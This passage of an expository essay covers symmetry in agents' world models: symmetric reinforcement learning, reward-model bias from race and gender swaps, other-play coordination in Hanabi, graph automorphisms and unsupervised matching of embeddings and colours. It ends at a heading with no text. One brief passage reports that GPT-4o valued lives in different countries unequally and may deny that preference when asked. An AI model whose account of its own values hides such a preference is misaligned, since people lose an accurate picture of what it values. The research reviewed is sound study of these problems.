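| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1 million steps, 8 seeds | The selective learner improved fastest, but the ordinary learner finished slightly higher |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 1 million steps, 8 seeds | The selective learner did best |
| Swimmer (symmetry nearly exact) | 1 million steps, 8 seeds | The strictly and approximately symmetric learners finished highest, with the selective learner slightly behind |
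| Fetch Reach (arm reaches a point) | 30,000 steps, 5 seeds | The selective, strictly symmetric and approximately symmetric learners did about equally well |
| UR5e Reach (arm must also match an orientation) | 500,000 steps, 5 seeds | The strictly and approximately symmetric learners became unstable or failed, and the selective learner did best |

Assuming a symmetry was therefore useful where it held almost exactly, but could ruin learning where it did not.

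### How an agent can detect a broken symmetry

The selective learner trains two predictors on the same experience. Both predict the next state from the current state and action, but only one has to respect the symmetry.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the move up from one cell, but nothing blocks the three corresponding moves when we rotate the grid. The unconstrained predictor can learn that the blocked move always fails and the other three always succeed. The symmetric predictor has to make the same forecast for all four. If the agent tries them equally often, the symmetric predictor's best forecast is a 0.25 probability of failure. The two predictors' probabilities then differ by 0.75 for the blocked move and by 0.25 for each of the others.

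When a disagreement is unusually large, the learner treats it as evidence that the symmetry has failed and stops relying on the symmetry in that case. The designer has to choose what counts as unusually large, but Chang and colleagues found that this requires only a rough idea of how often the symmetry fails.

This method can detect an obstacle that the state omits, because the obstacle still affects where the agent ends up. It cannot detect a feature that affects neither the predicted states nor the reward. Suppose room A contains a family's only photographs, and heat from the robot's motor slowly ruins them. If the robot's states and rewards do not depend on the photographs, both predictors can learn the same forecasts for the two rooms. More training will not make the predictors disagree, so the robot will keep treating the rooms as interchangeable.

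In the version where obstacles carry a penalty, the predictors also forecast rewards. That would help here only if someone had included the photographs in the reward. But then the robot would already have the goal its designers forgot to give it, one that distinguishes the rooms.

### Asking people which differences matter

The robot could ask people instead. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), researchers showed people two states and asked which one better respected a particular feature, or whether both respected it equally. People could also say whether a feature's importance depends on context. For instance, someone might care more about keeping a cup away from a laptop when the cup is full. If people answer "equally" about two states that a symmetry exchanges, that is evidence that the states don't differ in value with respect to that feature.

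*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks a language model a related question. A robot that learns from demonstrations can pick up accidental patterns in features the person was not thinking about, so the researchers give the language model a task and a list of features and ask it several times whether each feature is relevant. If most answers are "irrelevant", the method treats the feature as irrelevant, and the size of the majority determines how firmly it does so.

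Both methods start from a list of features, so they can reveal that a listed feature is irrelevant but not that a relevant one is missing. If the photographs are not on the list, nobody will be asked about them. How the researchers present the states may also matter. People could point out the photographs if they saw the real rooms, but not if they saw only a picture generated from the robot's model.

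Good questions may not be enough either. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), twelve people gave a robot demonstrations under three conditions, including one with explanations aimed at a feature that earlier demonstrations had left unclear. The average score for this feature, where higher is better, was 0.418 with an explanation and 0.412 without guidance in the first task, and 0.380 and 0.378 in the second. The explanations had a clearer effect on other features. In the first task, the standard deviation for the laptop feature was 3.36 times as large with an explanation as without guidance. More varied demonstrations could help a robot tell features apart, but twelve people are too few to establish much about such small differences in the averages.

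### When learned values break a symmetry people want

The opposite failure occurs when a system has learned to value two things differently but people want it to treat them alike. Researchers can look for this by changing one attribute, such as a person's gender, and checking whether the system's evaluation changes.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, did this with a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of the person involved, where this should make no difference, and scored the same answer under both prompts. Answers scored about 0.24 higher on average under the white or male prompt. They scored higher under that prompt in 69.0% of the comparisons for race and 73.8% of those for gender.

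Part of this bias has no effect on training, for the same reason that a shift was harmless to the agent on the endless line. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all their scores does not change which answer is better. But the reward model added more to some answers than to others. Answers written for the white prompt scored 0.331 higher under the white prompt than under the black one. Answers written for the black prompt scored only 0.153 higher under the white prompt. Half the difference between these figures, about 0.09, is a bonus for matching the prompt an answer was written for. This bonus, which is about 0.15 for gender, rewards the chatbot for giving different answers to different groups.

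When Demir and colleagues trained a small language model with these rewards, its answers became more helpful but its bias grew. Of the several remedies they tried, the best for open-ended answers compared the answers to both prompts by scoring them under the same prompt. All slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it.

Reward models for images have similar problems. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compares scores for images that match the same prompt but show people of different races or genders. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompt terms with the largest gender differences were occupations. The images were not perfectly matched, so other differences between them may explain some of the effect.

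Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in language models. They repeatedly asked a model to choose between two outcomes and fitted a utility function to its choices. They modelled the utility of N units of a good X, such as N lives in a particular country, as U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X. They then calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given number of units of another. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. The model may deny having such a preference if asked directly.

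Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first option cannot explain the result. But the model could answer only "A" or "B", and such choices may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Demir and colleagues found that one remedy did well on forced-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. The exchange rate is therefore better evidence of a bias than of how GPT-4o would act if lives were at stake.

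Japan and the United States differ in many ways, so swapping them is not a symmetry of any detailed model of the world. Most people would still want an agent to value the lives of people in both countries equally, because they think those differences do not affect the value of a life. Looking for symmetries in the agent's world model would not reveal this requirement.

We also cannot learn from a swap test which swaps should make no difference. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) points out that changing someone's social group and checking the output is easy on a large scale, but can ignore good reasons for treating groups differently, such as past discrimination. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) contrasts two questions. One asks whether there should be efforts to increase the number of Black or white Americans who work as sewing machine operators, and the other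 asks the same about university and college teachers. The paper uses the first as a case for equal treatment and the second as a case where the difference between the groups matters. A language model that never distinguished between the groups would pass a swap test on both questions.

Demir and colleagues therefore sorted their 2,582 pairs of prompts into three classes before testing how well their remedies worked:

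| Class | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answers should be equivalent | 1,737 | Cooking instructions |
| The answers should differ | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

A language model assigned the classes, following a policy that the researchers had developed with experts. The policy is one answer to Hospers's question about which respects are relevant, but Demir and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on value judgements that others could dispute.

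## The view that a swap harmless for the whole can matter for a part

The robot's model left out the family's photographs, which made rooms A and B different. A swap can also matter in a complete model if it affects only part of the world. Suppose a glove and a hand can each be left or right. Reflecting both turns a left glove on a left hand into a right glove on a right hand, which fits just as well. The goal "the glove fits" therefore passes the test for harmless translation, since U∘σ = U when σ reflects everything. Reflecting only the glove ruins the fit. That reflection is a symmetry of a model that contains only the glove, but not of one that also contains the hand.

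### Galileo's ship

Physicists often assume that symmetries only relate different descriptions of the same situation. If so, it seems odd that people have been observing their effects since Galileo. In *Empirical consequences of symmetries*, Greaves and Wallace (2011) explain this by distinguishing the whole world from its parts.

Galileo described how experiments in the closed cabin of a large ship come out the same whether the ship is standing still or moving steadily. On the view Greaves and Wallace adopt, giving the whole universe, shore included, the same extra velocity would change nothing. But if only the ship moves, its velocity relative to the shore changes, and a passenger can see this through a window.

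Greaves and Wallace write s for the state of the part, e for the state of its surroundings, and s∗e for the two together. Some pairs cannot occur, because a part and its surroundings have to match at the boundary. Suppose we apply a symmetry to the part alone. There are three possibilities:

- The result may describe the same world as before, whatever the surroundings are like. Greaves and Wallace call such a symmetry interior, and nobody can observe its effect.
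- The part and its surroundings may each stay as they were while the relation between them changes. This is what happens when the ship sails.
- The part may no longer match its surroundings, so that they have to change too. Michael Faraday sat inside a charged metal cage and could not detect the charge with candles or electrometers. The charge had raised the electric potential equally throughout the cage, which made no difference inside, but the charge on the cage was a real physical change.

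An agent is therefore free to choose a separate translation for one part of its model only if the symmetry is interior. Otherwise it has to translate the part and its surroundings together.

It can be hard to know what counts as the surroundings. Greaves and Wallace note that no part is perfectly isolated, and that Galileo's cabin would have been a different case if it had contained a GPS tracker. Wallace (2019) later asked in *Observability, redundancy and modality for dynamical symmetry transformations* when a symmetry shows that some of a theory's structure is redundant. He answers that it mostly depends on the symmetry, and that we can find out only by considering how the symmetry extends to other systems, especially measuring devices. Earman also argues in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference* that some symmetries do not indicate redundancy.

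The two-room robot cannot tell from its model of two sealed rooms that the choice between them is gauge freedom. Suppose the robot is in room A and its owner is waiting outside the door. Moving the robot to room B and the owner to that room's door would preserve the relation between them, but moving only the robot would leave the owner at the wrong door.

### A medicine and its mirror image

Many drug molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. As *Chiral Separations of Pyrethroic Acids Using Cyclodextrin Selectors* explains, the two forms have the same properties in surroundings that are not handed. But they can behave differently when they interact with other handed molecules, and most molecules in living things are handed.

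The cough medicine dextromethorphan, for example, has the same basic structure as an opioid, but according to *Pharmacological Aspects of Over-the-Counter Opioid Drugs Misuse* it hardly binds to opioid receptors. Its mirror image, levomethorphan, is a strong opioid. *Regulatory framework in Pakistan* lists a case in which levomethorphan contaminated the dextromethorphan in cough syrup. About 50 people died, according to the World Health Organization's *Medical Product Alert N°4/2013* (2013). All of them had a history of drug addiction and had misused such syrups for years with no reported unexpected reactions.

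If we could reflect the patient as well as the medicine, levomethorphan would act on the reflected body almost exactly as dextromethorphan acts on an ordinary one. Radioactive decay is not perfectly mirror-symmetric, but the resulting difference would be far too small for the patient to notice. The patient's food would need to be reflected too, because our bodies build proteins from only one of the two mirror-image forms of amino acids.

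Suppose an agent has separate models of the patient, the medicine and the food, and each model can be translated equally well by either of two mirror-image maps. If the agent picks a map at random for each model, all three will match only one time in four. Each translation is faultless by itself, but the agent can still go wrong when they don't match, as the agent on the ring could when its belief and its goal were translated through different maps.

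Reflecting a medicine does not change all its effects equally. Ethambutol, a drug for tuberculosis, can damage the optic nerve. *Ethambutol optic neuropathy* (Sudhakar, Acharya and Kini, 2025) reports that the form now in use does this to about 1% of patients on the recommended dose. Chiralpedia's *Ethambutol* says that this form is 500 times as potent as its mirror image, but that all forms are equally toxic to the optic nerve. If that is right, reflecting an ethambutol tablet would remove nearly all of its benefit and none of this risk. The medical reference work StatPearls also attributes the benefit to one form, but says that manufacturers dropped its mirror image because it was toxic.

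### Two players and ten levers

Agents that act together can likewise fail to match. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive what it pays; otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. The players cannot communicate beforehand and have no shared names for the levers, so nothing distinguishes the nine from one another.

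If both players choose at random among the nine, they match with probability 1/9 and expect about 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they are certain to get 0.9. A mixture is no better. If each player chooses the 0.9 lever with probability p, and otherwise one of the nine at random, they expect

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9,

which is greatest at p = 1. In fact, the odd lever would be the best choice if it paid anything more than 1/9.

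Researchers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which the players practise together until they do well. In the lever game, one pair might settle on lever 4 and another pair, trained in a separate run, on lever 7. Each pair would score 1 every time, but a player from one pair would score nothing with a player from the other.

Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, and let φ be a symmetry of the game. Applying φ to both strategies only relabels them and doesn't change the score, so J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂). But if φ is applied to only one player's strategy, the score J(π₁, φ(π₂)) can be much lower.

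*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical example. Two robots that meet head-on can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Self-play trains some robots to swerve left and others right, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time. Slowing down resembles the 0.9 lever because it may take a little longer but doesn't require the robots to agree on a side.

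### How other-play works

Other-play is Hu and colleagues' method for finding strategies of this kind. It looks for the pair of strategies with the highest average score when one player's strategy undergoes a random symmetry:

maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

In practice, training works as follows:

1. At the start of each game, the program draws a random symmetry for each player.
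2. Each player sees the game with the labels rearranged by its own symmetry, and the program converts its choices back.
3. The players receive the score as usual and adjust their strategies to improve it.

With this training, "both pull lever 4" is worth only 1/9, because the rearrangements usually send the players to different levers. "Both pull the 0.9 lever" is still worth 0.9, because no rearrangement moves that lever.

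Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colours or numbers, and try to play cards in the right order in each of five colours. The maximum score is 25. Recolouring the cards leaves the rules unchanged, so the game has 5! = 120 colour symmetries. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and compared their scores with two kinds of partner:

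| Training | With the partner it trained with | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and an extra prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable. Adding this task alone helped slightly more than using other-play alone, so colour symmetry cannot have been the only source of incompatible habits. Scores with training partners were almost identical throughout, so they did not reveal the problem.

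Twenty people from a board game club also played one game with an other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and the agents came from different training set-ups, so other-play may not account for the whole difference.

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built colour symmetry into the network by averaging its responses over recolourings. With ten recolourings, agents from separate runs scored an average of 16.08 when paired, compared with 15.32 for other-play. They note that symmetry is not enough for good teamwork, since an agent that plays at random is also perfectly symmetric.

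### Ties that other-play leaves open

Contrary to an argument by Hu and colleagues, Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play is not always the best method for players who share no labels. In their version of the problem, each designer receives a copy of the game with the same structure but randomly chosen labels, trains a team on it, and contributes one player. Each designer is in much the same position as an agent whose new model is isomorphic to its old one.

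Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other chose. Nothing distinguishes the levers in the first round, so the players have to choose at random, and their expected score for that round is 0.

If the players match in the first round, they can guarantee a match in the second by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. If they fail to match, they choose at random again and expect 0 from the second round. Both strategies are therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ in total, which makes them equally good under other-play. But if one player has learned to repeat and the other to switch, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the expected total is −½.

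Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain why other-play agents in Hanabi still scored over eight points less with new partners than with their own. They propose a tie-breaking rule that gives each strategy a number that does not depend on labels. Each designer trains several teams and keeps the strategy with the highest number. In two toy games, this brought separately trained players close to the best possible score.

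However, the designers have to agree on the rule in advance. In the experiments it was a randomly initialised neural network, and designers with different networks might have chosen different strategies. Treutlein and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory, because the original aim was for agents to coordinate without arbitrary agreements. Some rules are more natural, such as a preference for simplicity, which might favour repeating a successful choice. But in another of their games, the best strategies under other-play require one particular player to switch after a failure, and there seems to be no good reason to pick one player over the other.

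### Symmetries of the score

Other-play also misses incompatible habits that do not come from a symmetry of the game. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, therefore use a looser definition of symmetry. It allows any relabelling of actions and observations that turns every best strategy into another best strategy. (The strategies must also try poor actions occasionally, so that the relabelling has to work in situations that perfect play would never reach.)

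All the ordinary symmetries of a game meet this definition, but so do some other relabellings. In one example game, two players can match on action 0 and earn a point at once, or match on action 1 and earn it a step later. Swapping the actions changes the rules, because the two matches lead to different states. But the swap preserves the total score, so two teams could easily settle on different actions.

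The method does not require anyone to know the symmetries in advance. Each agent trains several strategies by self-play, holds them fixed, and searches for relabellings under which they still score well. It then uses the best relabellings for other-play. In Hanabi, the search usually meant fixing a swap of two actions and training a network to find a matching change in the observations.

Agents trained by self-play scored an average of 4.02 with partners from other runs. Other-play raised this to 8.61 when it used all 120 colour symmetries, and to 21.64 when it used just 11 learned relabellings. Scores with training partners stayed close to 24. Most of the incompatible habits in this experiment therefore seem to have come from something other than colour. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, who used a different training method.

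In Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, this caution raised the average score with new partners from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the score with training partners from 162 to 28. Agents that will only ever work with their training partners would do far better with self-play.

The two-lever game also remains unsolved. No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat after a match" into "switch after a match", so other-play still doesn't determine which to choose. Adding a third lever solves the problem. After a match, there are two other levers, so repeating is the only choice the players can be sure to share. After a mismatch, one lever remains unused, and both can switch to it. They match with probability 1/3 in the first round and with certainty in the second.

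### Two faultless translations

The same kind of failure can occur when agents translate their goals separately. Suppose two copies of the two-room robot have agreed to meet in room A. Their shared goal has utility 1 if they are in the same room and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't matter to them which room they use. Both robots then get new models in which the rooms are called 1 and 2. If one robot pairs 1 with A and the other pairs 1 with B, they will wait for each other in different rooms. If they choose their maps independently and at random, this happens half the time.

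Neither robot has made a mistake, since each translation preserves every prediction of the old model. The shared goal also passes the test for harmless translation, because swapping the rooms for both robots leaves its utility unchanged. But this test assumes that the same symmetry applies to everything in the model. If x and y are the two robots' locations and V is their shared utility function, the test requires only that

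V(σx, σy) = V(x, y) for every symmetry σ.

When the robots translate separately, their choice of maps is sure to be harmless only if

V(σx, τy) = V(x, y) for every pair of symmetries σ and τ.

This test is much more demanding. Separate swaps can turn any pair of locations into any other, so the robots would have to be indifferent between meeting and not meeting. But a plan can be safe even when the goal fails this test. For example, the players who choose the 0.9 lever will still meet there, whatever symmetries they apply to the rest of the game.

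One of the two agents may be a person. Suppose the robot's owner tells it every evening to wait in room A, which the owner recognises by its blue walls. The robot cannot see colours. One night it gets a new model, and the next evening it waits in room B, though the owner still means room A. No test of the robot's predictions would have found a fault, and neither would a test with a copy of the robot that uses the same map, just as Hanabi agents did well with their own training partners.

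### Whether one message or landmark is enough

The owner can often solve this problem just by pointing to the right room. If the robot and its owner can both identify one of the two rooms, only one translation is left. On the ring of six cells, one cell that both can identify is enough. If someone paints one of the nine equal levers red, both players can choose it even though the other eight are still interchangeable.

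However, a message helps only if both sides interpret it the same way. Suppose one robot tells the other which of two rooms to go to by lighting a red or green lamp. If they have not agreed which colour stands for which room, the second robot will guess correctly half the time, no better than without a lamp. Hu and colleagues found a similar failure in Hanabi. One self-play agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard the first card", but its partner took it to mean "play the second card".

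A shared landmark has the same limitation. In the two-lever game, a match in the first round gives the players a perfect landmark, since each knows which lever both chose. They can still fail in the next round if one returns to that lever and the other avoids it. Most people would probably return to it, but only because they expect others to think the same way. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about the puzzle of where to meet a friend you have lost in New York. People can solve it only because they share associations with particular places, since the structure of the problem doesn't single out an answer.

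So the reply works when the two sides already share enough to interpret the message or use the landmark. A person and a robot in the same building usually do, but two agents from different designers may not if they have only the structure of a task in common.

Trial and error can make up for this if the agents get several attempts. Treutlein and colleagues describe an earlier method in which agents choose at random among equally good actions until they coordinate. With nine equal levers, two agents need nine attempts on average, and can then do well for as long as both keep to the lever they found. The delay is acceptable if failed attempts do no harm. With a medicine and its mirror image, the first failure could be fatal, so the two sides need to confirm that their translations match before they act.

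## How much symmetry is left once evidence and history are used

An agent that changes its own model may not need anyone to confirm its translation. The early online response to de Blanc's paper, the one that proposed meta-preferences, also objected that an agent rarely has to construct a map between its models, because the evidence that makes it change models usually shows how they correspond. Its example is special relativity, which changed both the range of possible velocities and the rule for combining them.

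In Newton's physics, a passenger who walks forward at speed v on a train moving at speed u travels at u + v relative to the ground. In relativity, the passenger's speed is (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light. These two rules alone aren't enough to determine how to match the old velocities with the new ones. For any nonzero number k, matching each new velocity v with the old velocity k·artanh(v/c), where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, turns the new rule into the old one. If k is negative, the map reverses every direction. But physicists measure speeds with rulers and clocks under both theories, and a train that used to move at 30 metres per second still does. Among these maps, only the one with k = c fits that evidence, and it changes the train's speed by a few parts in 10¹⁵.

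Evidence can only help in this way if it is more probable under one map than under another. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that φ and σ∘φ are equally likely to be the right map. By Bayes' rule, its odds after seeing some evidence E are

P(E if φ is right) ÷ P(E if σ∘φ is right).

The two-room robot could replay its whole log of actions and readings through both models, but every reading was 20 degrees, as both maps predict, so the likelihood ratio between the maps is 1 however long the log is. If the robot gets a camera and sees blue walls while it believes it is in room A, it learns that A is the blue room. But it could not have learned from its thermometer that it was in A, so someone must have told it where it started.

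The objection therefore seems right about an agent that revises its model gradually and keeps track of where it is. It is weaker when a designer installs a new model trained separately on other data, since there may be no experience that connects the old model to the new one.

### What each anchor removes

Another online essay on translating between world models points out that the problem is much easier when both models have the same input and output channels, as de Blanc's do. We can then look for hidden states that play the same role between those inputs and outputs. If one model learned from ordinary photographs and the other from infrared ones, we have to match the channels too. The infrared model may directly observe something the other has to infer, such as whether a stove is hot.

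De Blanc's corridor shows how much the shared channels contribute. It has two actions and three readings, so if their labels could change, there would be 2! × 3! = 12 ways to match the channels of one corridor with those of an identical one. Only two of these preserve the rules, the one that changes nothing and the one that flips the corridor end for end. The flip would be enough to make the goal of standing at the right end ambiguous.

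Different anchors remove different symmetries:

| Anchor | Symmetries it removes | Example of a symmetry it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sensor readings | Those that exchange states with different readings | Swapping two rooms at 20 degrees |
| Shared actions | Those that change what an action does | Rotating the ring of six cells |
| Shared categories | Those that move a state into another category | Swapping two states in one category |
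| A matched pair of states | Those that move the matched state | Swapping two other states |

A matched pair can remove more symmetries when actions are also shared. Suppose a symmetry σ leaves state s in place, and some action always takes s to t. Because σ preserves the action's effect, the action must also take σ(s) to σ(t). Since σ(s) is s, σ(t) must be t, so σ leaves t in place as well. Repeating the argument shows that σ leaves in place every state the agent can reliably reach from s. On the ring, a single matched cell therefore removes every rotation except the one that moves nothing.

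The argument fails when actions have uncertain results. In the earlier example, an accident will hurt one of two people who are exactly alike. Even if the agent correctly matches the state before the accident, the two possible states after it remain interchangeable.

One matched cell is also not enough without shared actions. If "left" and "right" could swap on the ring, its flips would be symmetries too, making twelve symmetries in all. Matching one cell would still leave the flip that keeps that cell in place. Matching a second cell would rule out this flip, unless the second cell was directly opposite the first. For nine objects that can be rearranged freely, identifying them all takes eight matched pairs.

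### How often structure is enough

An agent without evidence or history to guide its choice has to rely on structure alone. Mathematicians have studied how often structures have symmetries, mainly in graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. In *Asymmetric Graphs*, Erdős and Rényi call a graph asymmetric if every rearrangement that moves at least one point changes which points are joined by lines. They proved that almost all large finite graphs are asymmetric.

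To see why, suppose we toss a coin for each pair of points to decide whether to connect them. Swapping two points is a symmetry only if they have the same connections to each of the other n − 2 points, which has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻². With 10 points there are 45 possible swaps, so the expected number that are symmetries is 45/256, or about 0.18. With 20 points it is about 0.0007. Rearrangements that move more points have to satisfy more conditions.

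By contrast, MacArthur, Sánchez-García and Anderson (2007), in *On Automorphism Groups of Networks*, found many symmetries in all eight real networks they studied. The US power grid, with 4,941 points, has about 5 × 10¹⁵² symmetries, and a map of the internet with 22,332 points has about 10¹¹²⁹⁸.

They attribute much of this to growth. A network that gains points one at a time tends to develop tree-like branches, and identical branches from the same fork are interchangeable. These networks also often have few connections, and a random graph is likely to have symmetries when its points average fewer connections than roughly the natural logarithm of the number of points. For the power grid that threshold is about 8.5, and its points average only 2.7 connections. But sparseness cannot fully explain the symmetries, since a network of human genes with 22 connections per gene still has about 6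 × 10¹³ of them.

Such large numbers of symmetries can come from a small part of a network. *On Automorphism Groups of Networks* breaks the symmetries of the gene network down into 39 independent sets. Thirty-six of them contain a single swap, two contain the 6 arrangements of three things, and one contains the 24 arrangements of four. Multiplying these gives 2³⁶ × 6² × 24, or about 6 × 10¹³ symmetries. To remove them all, an agent would need at most 43 matched genes out of 5,930, with one for each swap, two for each set of three and three for the set of four. *Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* (2018) describes the same pattern in other networks, with many small symmetric parts around a core that no symmetry moves. A goal that concerns only the core has the same translation under every symmetry.

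We can't infer directly from the theorem or the networks how symmetric an agent's world model will be. MacArthur and colleagues ignored the weights and directions of connections, which might have distinguished some of the points, and a world model also has readings and labelled actions that could do so. But people build hotels with identical rooms and factories that make identical parts, so a model of such places will have far more symmetries than a random graph. Real networks seem a better guide than the theorem. Most of their structure is fixed, but small groups of similar things remain interchangeable.

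### Matching without examples

Machine learning researchers often need to translate between two kinds of data without examples of matching pairs. For instance, they may have sketches and photographs of shoes, but no sketch and photograph of the same shoe. A common method is to train a network so that its translated sketches have the same probability distribution as the photographs.

Shrestha and Fu (2024) explain in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* why matching distributions can produce wrong translations. A measure-preserving automorphism is a transformation of the data that leaves its distribution unchanged. For example, if a quantity x has a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ, replacing x with 2μ − x swaps equally probable values on either side of the mean. Applying such a transformation before a correct translation gives another translation that matches the distributions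 just as well. In tests on rotating pictures of handwritten digits by 90 degrees, several well-known methods sometimes changed one digit into another.

Shrestha and Fu prove that a transformation of this kind exists for every continuous distribution that meets mild conditions. In one dimension, it is easy to construct by exchanging the value at the 10th percentile with the value at the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on. The transformation only has to preserve how common values are. Symmetry is rare in graphs because a transformation must also preserve how each point relates to every other.

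One solution is to divide both collections into categories and match the distributions within each one. Suppose x has mean μ₁ in one category and a different mean μ₂ in another. The flip 2μ₁ − x preserves the first distribution but not the second, so it is no longer a symmetry of the whole. In general, the translation is unique if, for any two separate regions of the data, at least one category gives them different probabilities. If the probability that any given pair of categories fails this condition is at most ρ, then I categories determine the translation with probability at least 1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2). For ρ = 0.5, this lower bound rises from 50% with two categories to over 98% with four.

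For the digits, they used the ten digit labels as categories. Their method scored 0.11 on a measure of visual difference from the correct picture, and the best method without labels scored 0.25. They also translated outlines of shoes into photographs turned by 90 degrees, using four types of shoe as categories. Their method scored 0.29 on this task, and the best alternative, which had the same information, scored 0.38.

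### Replacing categories with one pair

Labelling everything can be expensive, and a later method requires much less. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove that one correct pair is enough if the true translation is sparse. Roughly, this means that each feature of the input affects only some features of the output, in a pattern that lets us tell the input features apart. Their proof has three steps:

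1. Among the translations that match the distributions, choose the sparsest. It can differ from the true one only by rearranging the input features and changing the scale of each.
2. Because the distributions must still match, each feature can only keep its percentiles or reverse them. With two features, there are 2 possible orders and 2² possible combinations of reversals, so at most 8 candidates remain.
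3. Reversing the percentiles leaves only the median in place, so a pair chosen at random is almost certain to conflict with every candidate except the true one.

In a test with two features, a single pair reduced the average error from 0.83 to 0.17. In the digit task, one random pair gave an error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for the earlier method with all its labels. For the shoes, Shrestha and colleagues needed ten pairs to do almost as well as the earlier method, partly because the real translation is only approximately sparse. When they matched two kinds of measurement on lung cancer cells, one pair meaningfully improved the results only when combined with the sparsity requirement.

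A small anchor can be enough if the structure has already ruled out most alternatives. However, the theorem assumes an exact pair, so it does not cover an agent that is slightly wrong about its one anchor.

### Texts and colours

Richer structure can sometimes replace the anchor. A text embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but different models produce incompatible lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained translators between pairs of models, using a million texts for each model and no texts shared between the two sets.

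They then gave the translator new texts and checked whether each translated list was closer to the correct one than to any of 8,191 others. Across twenty translations between five models, this was true for 82% to 100% of the texts. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, the rate ranged from 1% to 100%. With a model called CLIP, which learned partly from images, the rate was never above 72% and was sometimes close to zero.

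The researchers trained the translator to match distributions and, among other things, to preserve how similar texts were to one another. For one pair of models, it was correct for 91% of texts with the similarity requirement and for almost none without it. Removing some of the other components lowered accuracy just as much, so preserving similarity was necessary but not sufficient.

Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) achieved similar or better results with a much simpler method. It clusters each model's text embeddings, then matches the two sets of clusters so that the similarities among one model's clusters agree as closely as possible with those among the other's. Dar repeated this search 30 times, kept the best-scoring match, and used it to fit what is essentially a rotation of one model's space onto the other's.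 These results suggest that text embeddings have few symmetries, at least when both models learned from similar material.

People's judgements of colour give a more mixed picture. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness how similar various pairs of colours were, from a set of 93. They combined the answers of 128 people at a time and matched the colours of two such groups without using their names. They tried 200 searches for each match and kept the one with the best score. The table gives averages over 20 pairs of groups:

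| Groups | Correct colour matched | Correct colour among the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

In one comparison of a typical group with a colour-blind group, their similarity judgements had a correlation of 0.66, but the best-scoring match paired only one of the 93 colours correctly. Kawakita and colleagues think the likely cause is that colour-blind people judge greens and reds to be close together. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, they found matches ranging from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Overall resemblance between two models is therefore poor evidence that an agent has found the right translation. No participant judged more than 162 of the 4,371 colour pairs, so the study compared only groups. Individuals with typical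 vision might match less well than the groups did.

### Matching concepts is not matching values

All these experiments measure how often a method makes the right match, but none of them attaches a goal to the things being matched and measures the loss from a wrong match. That loss can be large even when errors are rare, or small when they are common. A text translator that is 99% accurate still gets about 82 texts in 8,192 wrong, which is serious if the goal concerns one of those. Half the colours in the typical groups went to the wrong partner, but the right one was usually among the best five. An agent whose goal is to paint a door some warm colour might lose very little from such errors, while one that has to reproduce the exact red of a flag would often fail.

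Even a perfect match would not show that two agents have the same values. Two people can agree about how similar every pair of colours is and have opposite favourites. Kawakita and colleagues report that the same method can match typical people's colours with those of large language models, but they warn against concluding that the models experience colour as people do. The philosopher Keith Allen makes a similar objection in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. Such a match also does not justify concluding that a language model likes the colours its users like. A match lets an agent carry over a goal it already has, but does not show that it was the right goal.

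### When two maps are nearly tied

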